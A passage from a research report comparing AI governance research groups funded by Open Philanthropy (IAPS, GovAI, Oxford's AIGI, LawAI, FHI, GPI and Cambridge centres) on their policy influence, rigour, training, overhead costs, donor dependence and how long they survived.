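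The case for Bullock's influence on the FRONTIER Act is similar. He had written that he could support a bill that preempted only the state laws it replaced, and the July version came close to that. Trahan's office had already signalled that it might fix two other faults he identified, in the auditing and whistleblower provisions. But he was one of many critics, and Trahan does not appear to have credited him publicly.

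In R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer describes his own role modestly. Weil's proposal for punitive damages has had no comparable success. None of the measures in the first table includes it or O'Keefe's law-following AI.

The evidence of influence on federal bills is strongest for state legislators. Bullock found that parts of the Great American AI Act copied SB 53 almost word for word. Trahan cited the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities as her reason for supporting the draft at all.

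## What the university setting added and cost compared with think tanks

Supporters of basing research at universities say it makes the work more rigorous, gives young people longer training and protects scholars from their donors. Critics reply that universities hire and publish slowly, charge too much overhead and keep researchers away from the officials who need them. Comparing three of Open Philanthropy's grantees, each at a different kind of institution, provides a rough check on these claims.

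The think tank in this comparison is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* promised both deep research and quick briefings for decision-makers. Open Philanthropy gave IAPS $3,011,895 in January 2024 (Good Ventures, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, 2024) and $828,049 that April (Open Philanthropy, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, 2024). A two-year award of $11.5 million followed in April 2025 (Good Ventures, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, 2025). The three grants come to about $15.4 million, nearly as much as GovAI's published total.

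The table compares IAPS with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) and GovAI. Its figures come mainly from IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025), AIGI's *Autumn Newsletter* (2025) and GovAI's report for 2025. A dash means that these sources do not give the figure.

| | IAPS (think tank) | AIGI (university centre) | GovAI (independent institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy grants published for 2025 | $11.5 million over two years | $5.4 million over four years | about $6.2 million |
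| Spending in 2025 | – | – | $11.9 million |
| Full-time staff at year end | – | – | 40 |
| Staff growth | 10 joined | 2 postdoctoral researchers joined | from about 30 to 40 |
| Papers and reports | 8 "major reports" | 9 in the newsletter's research summary | 28 |
| Trainees | 29 fellows | 7 new doctoral students | 81 fellows |
| Length of training | three months | usually three or four years | three months |
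| Applications | more than 5,600 | – | 18,000 |

The publication counts are not directly comparable. GovAI's 28 publications include large collaborations to which its staff contributed a small part. GovAI and AIGI both list the same survey on thresholds for advanced AI, and IAPS and LawAI both list what appears to be the same study of how the American government could bring in technical experts during an AI crisis.

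Open Philanthropy also did not assign its grantees to institutions at random. GovAI's staff chose to leave Oxford, and funders give more to groups they expect to do well. GovAI is the only one of the three to have worked in two types of institution, but AI became a major political subject soon after it moved. Differences between the columns may therefore reflect people and timing as much as the type of institution.

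### Peer review and corrections

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and so escaped academia's drawbacks, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Peer review is the most obvious strength they may have lost, though AIGI's researchers still use it. Fazl Barez had four papers accepted in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and Nicholas Caputo published an article on law and AI alignment in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology.

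Researchers outside universities can also publish in academic outlets. LawAI's staff published in the Fordham Law Review and with Oxford University Press in 2025. These outlets are not always demanding. Students edit most American law reviews, so a legal article may have had little expert review wherever its author works. AIGI's workshop at a machine learning conference in Vancouver accepted 64 of 80 submissions as posters, which is a good way to bring people together but does little to select for quality.

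Colleagues do much of the checking informally. In one case, GovAI, an independent institute, helped to review academics' work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), several of whose authors held university fellowships, thanks GovAI for hosting a meeting about an early draft and names 11 people who gave detailed comments there or afterwards.

No institutional setting prevented mistakes. The windfall clause paper, from Oxford, underestimates the promise's present cost on its own assumptions, and GovAI's latest annual report gives two different numbers of fellows. How often each group corrects its published errors would be a better test of rigour, but none of the three groups mentions any corrections in its account of 2025. Universities have a clearer advantage in doctoral work, because examiners can refuse to pass a thesis.

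### From question to publication

IAPS held an expert panel the day after the White House released its AI Action Plan, and published a rapid analysis. LawAI also responded quickly in November 2025, publishing its doubts about a leaked draft of the executive order on state AI laws, weeks before President Trump signed it.

University researchers can also work to political deadlines. AIGI compared AI companies' safety practices with the third draft of the European code of practice while the text could still change. Journal publication is much slower. Gabriel Weil's main article on liability should appear in 2027, although other scholars have been debating drafts of it for years.

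The delay comes mostly from journals, and a university author can avoid it by posting a draft. A young academic who needs a permanent job has less reason to spend a month on a briefing that no appointment committee will count. Nobody can calculate how much slower universities are on average because none of the three groups reports when its projects began.

### Freedom to hire

FHI's hiring freeze is the worst case on record, but it was not typical of Oxford. AIGI has two new postdoctoral researchers with doctorates in mathematics and computer science, one on random graphs and the other on cause and effect in quantum networks. A philosophy faculty might have struggled to appoint either of them. Marta Ziosi, who leads AIGI's work on AI best practices, also expected to recruit a larger team.

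GovAI and IAPS added people much faster than AIGI. GovAI's research team alone grew from 11 to 17 in 2025. But IAPS's award is much larger than AIGI's, so funding could explain most of the difference in growth.

A think tank may also have a host. IAPS is legally part of Rethink Priorities, relies on its operations department and answers to its board. This constrains IAPS less than a faculty would, because supporting such projects is part of Rethink Priorities' work. Which organisation employs the staff seems to matter less than whether its administrators regard the group's work as their job.

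### Access to officials

The European code of practice is the best comparison, because people from all the main kinds of institution worked on it. Ziosi helped to draft it while at AIGI, Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair, and LawAI's director advised the European AI Office. Evidently, people could take part with or without an Oxford affiliation.

IAPS makes more specific claims about its influence in Washington than AIGI does. It reports that the Chip Security Act drew on its research into location verification, a way of checking where an exported AI chip has ended up, and that another bill used its proposal to protect whistleblowers who report chip smuggling. It also says the AI Action Plan reflects its recommendations. Only IAPS makes these claims, and self-reporting is the weakest kind of evidence of influence. They are still plausible, since a think tank whose staff regularly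 brief congressional offices can offer a proposal when someone is drafting a bill.

Universities may be better at bringing together experts from rival countries. In July 2025 AIGI and several partners, including Tsinghua University, held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and emergency response for AI disasters, with experts from China, Britain and the United States. AIGI has also hosted Chinese, European and American legal scholars in Oxford. IAPS might find such meetings harder to arrange, because it has catalogued the smuggling of chips into China and recommended stronger export controls. However, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also co-hosted the Shanghai workshop.

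### Training

AIGI's doctoral students have years to learn and test a method, while GovAI's and IAPS's fellows have three months. But the fellowships reach many more people, including some who would never return to university. According to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, ten of the 28 fellows were senior, among them a former US Army official, a British diplomat and a Marine Corps pilot.

Rutgers reposted the terms for its students, listing stipends of $15,000 for a fellow and $22,000 for a senior fellow. If everyone took the full stipend, the 2026 group cost $490,000, before mentors' time and other expenses. That is less than a third of what UCLA received in 2017 for a project with two fellows. But the UCLA fellows had far longer to do research, and both became professors, so the cheaper programme is not necessarily better.

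The short fellowships also depend on universities. Eleven of the 28 people in IAPS's 2026 group were studying for a degree at the time, and most of the others already had one. IAPS employed them for a summer, so it provided only part of their training.

Not all university centres teach. Ough writes that FHI's staff had no teaching duties because Bostrom wanted to shield them from the routine demands of academic life. At AIGI, however, Barez taught a new AI safety course in the Department of Engineering Science, and it drew a larger audience than expected.

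*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes the fellowships at nonprofits and companies as an effective way to train junior researchers, but finds that they reflect the field's "methodological insularity". It recommends that they teach more research with human participants, such as studies of how people use AI. Universities already have departments that specialise in these methods, so a doctoral student can learn them from people outside AI safety.

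### What reaches research from $1 million

Overheads, or indirect costs, are expenses that projects share, such as accounting and buildings. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* applies the funder's 10% limit for universities to a project's direct costs, not to the whole grant. A university may therefore spend $10 of a $110 grant on overheads, but spending $10 of a $100 grant would break the rule, because $10 is about 11% of the remaining $90.

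UCLA charges 57.5% for research on campus, a rate it negotiated with the federal government. The amount left for research is the grant divided by one plus the rate:

| $1 million grant | At the funder's 10% limit | At UCLA's 57.5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $909,091 | $634,921 |
| Overhead | $90,909 | $365,079 |

The limit moves about $274,000 from the university's general budget to the project. The difference would be smaller for a grant that supports many students, because UCLA does not charge overhead on tuition and scholarships. If $200,000 of the grant went on these, about $708,000 would reach the project at the higher overhead rate. The project money also has to cover staff benefits, which UCLA's *Colleges and Universities Rate Agreement* (2026) sets at 20.3% of salary for postdoctoral researchers and 43.3% for other academic staff in the current financial year.

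Universities often accept a foundation's lower overhead rate. The University of California allows exceptions for some nonprofits. Under the University of Louisville's *Indirect Costs / F&A*, the university accepts a nonprofit's limit if it is published and applies equally to everyone, which gives funders a good reason to publish one. Open Philanthropy's terms are not unusually harsh. NIH (2025), the American government's medical research funder, cited a study that found the most common overhead rate paid by foundations was zero. NIH was arguing for lower overheads at the time, but the Gates Foundation's maximum of 15% is also close to Open Philanthropy's.

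On these terms, a university is the cheapest place to run a project. Other organisations can typically charge Open Philanthropy 15% for overheads, which would leave $869,565 of the same grant for research. But if UCLA's overheads really were 57.5%, supporting $909,091 of research would cost it $522,727, and it would have to find about $432,000 of that elsewhere. The gap is probably much smaller for a law or philosophy project, since UCLA applies the same rate to laboratories and offices. Harvard's *Indirect Costs* says that when a company or foreign government pays less than the full rate, the researcher has to make up the shortfall.

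A large gift can therefore burden the faculty that receives it, as happened with FHI. GovAI has no host to absorb such costs, but general support lets it pay them in full. Its overheads in 2023 equalled about 39% of its other spending, and in 2025 roughly a fifth of its budget went on facilities and equipment, including the new London office. A university's 10% overhead does not necessarily mean that it is more efficient than GovAI, because the host may be absorbing some of the costs.

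### How one donor can shape a field

A donor can influence a field without asking researchers to change their conclusions. If it funds both the fellowships through which people enter the field and the organisations that later hire them, people in the field may come to share its view of which problems matter. Researchers who disagree can still say so, but fewer of them get the time to develop their ideas.

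*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the best published statement of this concern. It treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares moral convictions and a sense of what counts as knowledge, and describes four ways in which the community's ideas develop and spread: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A notice for a talk on the research, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, adds that members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which secures them a continuing voice in debates about AI.

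*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) identifies three dangers from the same study: a monoculture of ideas, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and too much policy influence for a small group. Ahmed and colleagues studied a whole community, not Open Philanthropy's grantees in particular, and an ethnography can't establish what people would have written with a different funder. But the pattern they describe is easy to find among the grantees.

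The funder deliberately expands the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving employee, describes the job of one team there as, roughly, increasing the amount of talent working on catastrophic risks. People then move between the organisations the funder supports. IAPS's 2026 fellows include a former GovAI fellow and a former LawAI fellow, and some GovAI fellows have gone on to LawAI.

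The organisations are also linked through their boards. LawAI's board includes Jonas Freund, who leads GovAI's risk management team, and Robert Trager, a director of AIGI in Oxford. At the end of 2025, GovAI's board included Toby Ord, a senior researcher at AIGI, and Helen Toner, then interim head of the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to launch. Below board level, Andrew Sutton is an affiliate of both GovAI and AIGI, and a GovAI programme specialist helps AIGI with strategy.

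Some overlap is inevitable in a field with few experts, and there is no sign that any director has suppressed research. But an official who gets the same advice from GovAI, LawAI and Oxford may count it as three independent opinions, although some of the same people help run all three. A junior researcher who falls out with one organisation may also worry about applying to the others.

These ties do not always depend on how much money an organisation receives from the funder. Open Philanthropy's published grants are a tiny part of LawAI's income, yet LawAI's board is closely connected to two of the funder's main grantees. IAPS, by contrast, relies on one foundation for money, and its two-year grant will need renewing in 2027. IAPS refuses money from companies and any other money that it believes might compromise its independence, which protects it from the AI industry but does not reduce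 its reliance on the foundation.

### Whether universities are less exposed

Funders can influence university research too. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) observes that funding often drives academic research, because professors have to raise money to hire students and researchers. The paper is mainly concerned with the AI industry, but a foundation's money could have the same effect. Tenure protects professors' salaries, but not postdoctoral researchers whose contracts depend on the next grant.

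The effect would show up more in what people study than in what they conclude. *Studying People to Study AI* argues that a field's leading institutions influence which gaps seem worth filling and which methods seem rigorous. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that AI safety research is largely separate from AI ethics research, and says that effective altruism has heavily influenced the safety side. Open Philanthropy is transparent about its priorities, and a private donor has no duty to fund every subject. But a government that takes most of its advice from this donor's grantees may hear much more about catastrophes than about other problems, such as discrimination by the software it already uses.

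Defenders of the grantees can point first to disclosure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists its authors' funding by name: three had money from Open Philanthropy, one had a grant from OpenAI and another had support from Google. Open Philanthropy also publishes many of its grants. Disclosure is a weaker defence for LawAI, which does not name its main donors. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would go further and require researchers to share their materials. Outsiders could then check the work without trusting the people behind it, but they still could not see which studies went unfunded.

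The grantees also disagree with one another. Weil, whose research Open Philanthropy supported, wrote one of his articles to rebut a piece co-written by Anderljung of GovAI, which receives far more Open Philanthropy money than Weil does. GovAI researchers argued for considering licences for frontier models, while LawAI's director still opposed a strict licensing regime three years later. These disagreements are good evidence that the funder does not dictate conclusions, but weaker evidence that it supports a variety of views, because all of these grantees accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and argue about how to prevent it. A grant to a serious scholar who thinks the danger is exaggerated would be more convincing evidence of variety.

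Academic freedom is the best argument for basing this work in universities. Noam Kolt's laboratory in Jerusalem has public research money as well as philanthropic support, and AIGI's doctoral students have supervisors in permanent posts who can defend an unwelcome result. IAPS's analysts have no such protection if their main donor loses interest. The drawback for donors is that a university can also ignore their views on how a centre should be run, as Open Philanthropy found with FHI.

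## How long the centres lasted and what kept them alive

A centre can close even when its professors have tenure. Ough cited the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as a centre that, unlike FHI, had survived the bureaucracy of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI.

An organisation's funding, its people's careers and its ideas can last for different lengths of time, so parts of it can outlast the organisation itself. UCLA's AI PULSE project stopped, but both of its fellows became professors. GovAI has continued to operate since its founder moved to Google DeepMind.

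An organisation's age can be unclear. GovAI counts its age from 2016, but it had a sponsor until 2024 and called 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation. Its British company dates from 7 August 2024, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)*.

The table shows the main research grantees and two Cambridge centres as they stood in December 2026.

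| Group | Started | Last sign of activity | Status | Main known funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | Closing statement, April 2024 | Closed | Oxford Martin School, European Research Council, Open Philanthropy |
| GPI, Oxford | 2018 | Closure, July 2025 | Closed | Open Philanthropy, among others |
| AI PULSE, UCLA | 2017 | Last papers, 2020 | Stopped | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI | 2016 (left Oxford in 2021) | Staff list, November 2026 | Active | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy |
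| Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) | 2020 | Fellowship applications open until January 2027 | Active | Mostly unnamed |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) | 2023 | Articles in 2026 | Active | Open Philanthropy |
| Governance of AI Lab, Jerusalem | By 2026 | Papers in 2026 | Active | Israel Science Foundation, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | By January 2024 | Fellowship in 2026 | Active | Open Philanthropy |
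| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Course on nuclear weapons, 2026 | Active | Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2015 (first grant) | Staff list, 2026 | Active | Leverhulme Trust |

All three groups that ended belonged to universities, but so do four of the seven that survive. The two Cambridge centres are older than any of the independent organisations. GovAI left Oxford five and a half years ago, and FHI was still growing five and a half years after it was founded.

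### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good. It looked much more secure than the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). GPI lists papers in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, 20 academic workshops and a training programme for young economists, with 14 placements at institutions including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. It kept hiring after the faculty had frozen FHI's appointments, so fitting in with the department probably helped it last longer.

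Some of GPI's work was about AI. Elliott Thornley studied how to design agents that would let people shut them down. Hilary Greaves, GPI's founding director, helped write a 2024 paper with GovAI's Markus Anderljung on how society could adapt to advanced AI. David Thorstad, a philosopher at GPI, argued against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence. He also challenged the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. His work is some evidence that Open Philanthropy's money supported dissent, although the grants were for the institute, not specifically for him.

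GPI did not say in its final notice why it was closing. The end of a grant may have been the reason, because four years from Open Philanthropy's June 2021 award would have run out a month before the closure. But Open Philanthropy had since added at least £4.46 million for GPI's operating costs, partly through Effective Ventures, and GPI had other donors.

The funder was not short of money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history and over 50% more than the year before. The funder may still have preferred to use the money elsewhere, or Oxford or GPI's own staff may have decided to stop.

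GPI's leadership was also unsettled. Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves. She later resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales became acting director. Hiring a director on leave from another university makes it easier to attract an established scholar, but that scholar has a permanent job to go back to.

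### Two centres at Cambridge

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies the opportunities and dangers of AI. It began with a much longer grant than Open Philanthropy normally makes. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) announced just over $15 million for a ten-year centre, with branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) gives the amount as £10 million. Bostrom was to lead the Oxford branch. CFI is still open, more than ten years after the December 2015 announcement.

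During those years CFI built up a body of students, which most of Open Philanthropy's grantees lack. It teaches on two master's courses in AI ethics. In the University of Cambridge's advertisement *Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI*, which closed in February 2025, CFI justified a new permanent post by student demand for teaching and supervision. The appointee could stay until retirement age after passing a five-year probation.

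Lucius Caviola, a psychologist who had worked at GPI, now holds a post with almost exactly that title, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. So Cambridge has given at least one GPI researcher a secure place to continue their research. Christoph Winter of LawAI also holds his Cambridge post at CFI.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge's older centre, joined CFI and a third centre in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity in November 2023, according to *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. The institute spends about £6 million a year, and University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026) advertises for a permanent manager to run its recruitment, budgets and grants. FHI had only a part-time administrator in its last years.

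The merger also spreads the financial risk. Leverhulme's £10 million averages £1 million a year, about a sixth of the three centres' current combined spending. Losing it would hurt CFI far more than the other two, but the merged institute would still have administrators and students.

CSER has survived a change of leader. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. In 2026 the centre launched an open textbook and course on nuclear weapons, which the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes. CSER still works on AI, and has a researcher on AI and democratic institutions. But a donor who cares about one subject cannot assume that a surviving centre will keep working on it.

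Jobs at CSER can also be less secure than the one at CFI. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) offered a temporary contract for research and teaching.

### Which explanations fit

A founder's departure seems to matter less than one might expect. GovAI grew after Allan Dafoe left, and CSER has outlasted its founding executive director. FHI closed with its founder still in charge. GPI closed after Greaves stepped down, but two other people led it in between.

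Permanent posts help a centre most when the university creates them for the centre's subject. Edward Parson's tenure at UCLA did not keep AI PULSE going. Caviola's post at CFI is different because it requires him to teach and study AI. If he left, Cambridge would still have students on AI courses, and so a reason to replace him.

Fit with the host department explains why GPI had an easier time than FHI, but not why GPI closed. Legal independence does not explain which centres survived either, since AIGI and the Cambridge centres have survived without it. LawAI and GovAI have done well outside universities, but they are the well-known cases, and other spin-outs and institutes may have failed in their first year without leaving much trace.

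The same bias affects any estimate of how often university centres survive their first grant. An unbiased estimate would need to follow every centre that opened in a given period, including obscure ones. The cases here only show how much centres' lifespans can vary. Sandberg writes that Oxford set up FHI for an initial three years, and it lasted almost 19. AI PULSE ended at about the time its first grant was due to run out, while CFI has reached the end of a ten-year term and remains open.

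Universities also close centres outside this field. Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026) reports that University College London planned to disband its interdisciplinary institute for the arts and humanities that July because it was not financially sustainable. The university wanted its faculties to support such work instead. A centre shared by several disciplines can be easy to cut to save money if none of them depends on it for teaching.

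An endowment, a sum invested to provide a permanent income, would avoid the problem of expiring grants, but none of Open Philanthropy's published grants to these groups is an endowment. At a payout of 4% a year, it would take £25 million to provide the roughly £1 million that AIGI receives annually. Endowing a single post is more affordable. The top salary in the CFI advertisement, £58,596, would take about £1.5 million, before pension and other costs. But endowing a post commits the donor to a subject that may look unimportant in 30 years, so it makes sense for only a few posts.

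### How long the money would last

Dependence on one donor does not reliably predict which groups survive. Open Philanthropy funded AI PULSE, which stopped, and is the main funder of IAPS and GovAI, which are growing. But a group that depends on one donor can look healthy until that donor declines to renew its grant.

Reserves determine how long a group could keep running while it looked for another donor. The table uses the reserves FHI reported before its 2017 gift and the net assets in LawAI's tax filings. It assumes that all income stops and that each group can spend everything it has.

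| Group and date | Reserves | Spending per year | Months of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, before the 2017 gift | £327,000 | about £1 million | 4 |
| FHI, with the planned addition | £1,327,000 | about £1 million | 16 |
| LawAI, end of 2023, at 2023 spending | $225,945 | $1,116,668 | 2 |
| LawAI, end of 2024, at 2024 spending | $6,023,466 | $2,055,293 | 35 |
| LawAI, end of 2024, at 2025 spending | $6,023,466 | $5.1 million | 14 |

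In one year, LawAI's reserves rose from two months of spending to almost three years. Its growth then reduced them to 14 months. A new institute may therefore be more likely to survive if it hires slowly after a large gift, even if it could find good people for every post.

Losing only its largest donor, the National Philanthropic Trust, would hurt LawAI less. The trust supplied about 63% of LawAI's revenue in 2024. If it had stopped giving and everyone else had given as much as in 2024, LawAI would have had a shortfall of roughly $2.2 million a year at its 2025 spending, which its reserves would have covered for about 32 months. This estimate is rough because the trust may have passed on gifts from several donors and some of LawAI's assets may have been restricted.

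GovAI spends nearly $1 million a month, and Open Philanthropy's support equals about half of that. Each $1 million in reserve would last a month if GovAI had no income, or about two months if it lost only Open Philanthropy's support. GovAI could cut staff, who account for about 60% of its costs, but some other costs, such as the rent on its London office, would be harder to reduce quickly.

The time left on the award is a better guide for groups with fixed awards. IAPS's two-year grant dates from April 2025, so it has about four months left unless the funder renews it. AIGI's four-year grant has about 27 months left, which gives its leaders much more time to plan for a loss of funding.

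Coefficient Giving has attracted other donors, so its income depends less on Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. That helps grantees if the couple lose interest in AI, but it helps much less if Coefficient Giving's staff decide that a grantee is no longer worth supporting, because donors who follow the same recommendation can all stop giving at once.

### Whether closing can be a success

Some people connected with FHI think a research centre need not last for ever. Sandberg describes FHI's usual method as starting work on a neglected topic, showing that progress is possible, attracting others to it and then moving on. By 2010, for example, FHI was winding down its research on enhancing human abilities. Academics were still very interested, but FHI thought other subjects would matter more over the coming years.

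Toby Ord made a similar argument at FHI's farewell gathering. He said that FHI had achieved a lot, that what had grown out of it was doing well, and that perhaps it was acceptable if nothing replaced its particular kind of organisation.

Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments that became standard in the industry. In 2011 the Oxford Martin School and FHI started a programme on the effects of future technology, through which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne developed their well-known estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Other programmes at the school continued the research for many years after the original one ended, and Osborne now co-directs AIGI.

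The objection is that this reasoning can be used to excuse any failure. When any centre closes, its staff find other jobs and its papers remain in libraries, whether it had finished its work or could not find funding. A closure should count as a success only if the centre chose to stop or others had already taken over its most important work.

FHI's closure was involuntary, but it did less damage to AI governance research than it would have done in 2018, because GovAI had already moved that work elsewhere. The loss was greater for people who wanted to study questions that did not yet have an established field. They can now join an organisation devoted to AI governance, but it may be harder to find one that will pay them to study a subject as neglected as AI governance once was.

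GPI's closure is harder to present as a success. Its closure notice says that interested researchers will continue many parts of its work, but it also invites readers to sign up for news of "any future research endeavours" that continue its mission, which suggests that no successor was ready. Its alumni still have their careers, but the programme that trained them has ended and will not train any new economists.

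AIGI could avoid this ambiguity by deciding, before its grant ends in early 2029, what it needs to hand over. If Oxford's engineering and computer science departments were by then admitting and funding doctoral students in AI governance without AIGI's help, it could close with little loss to later students.
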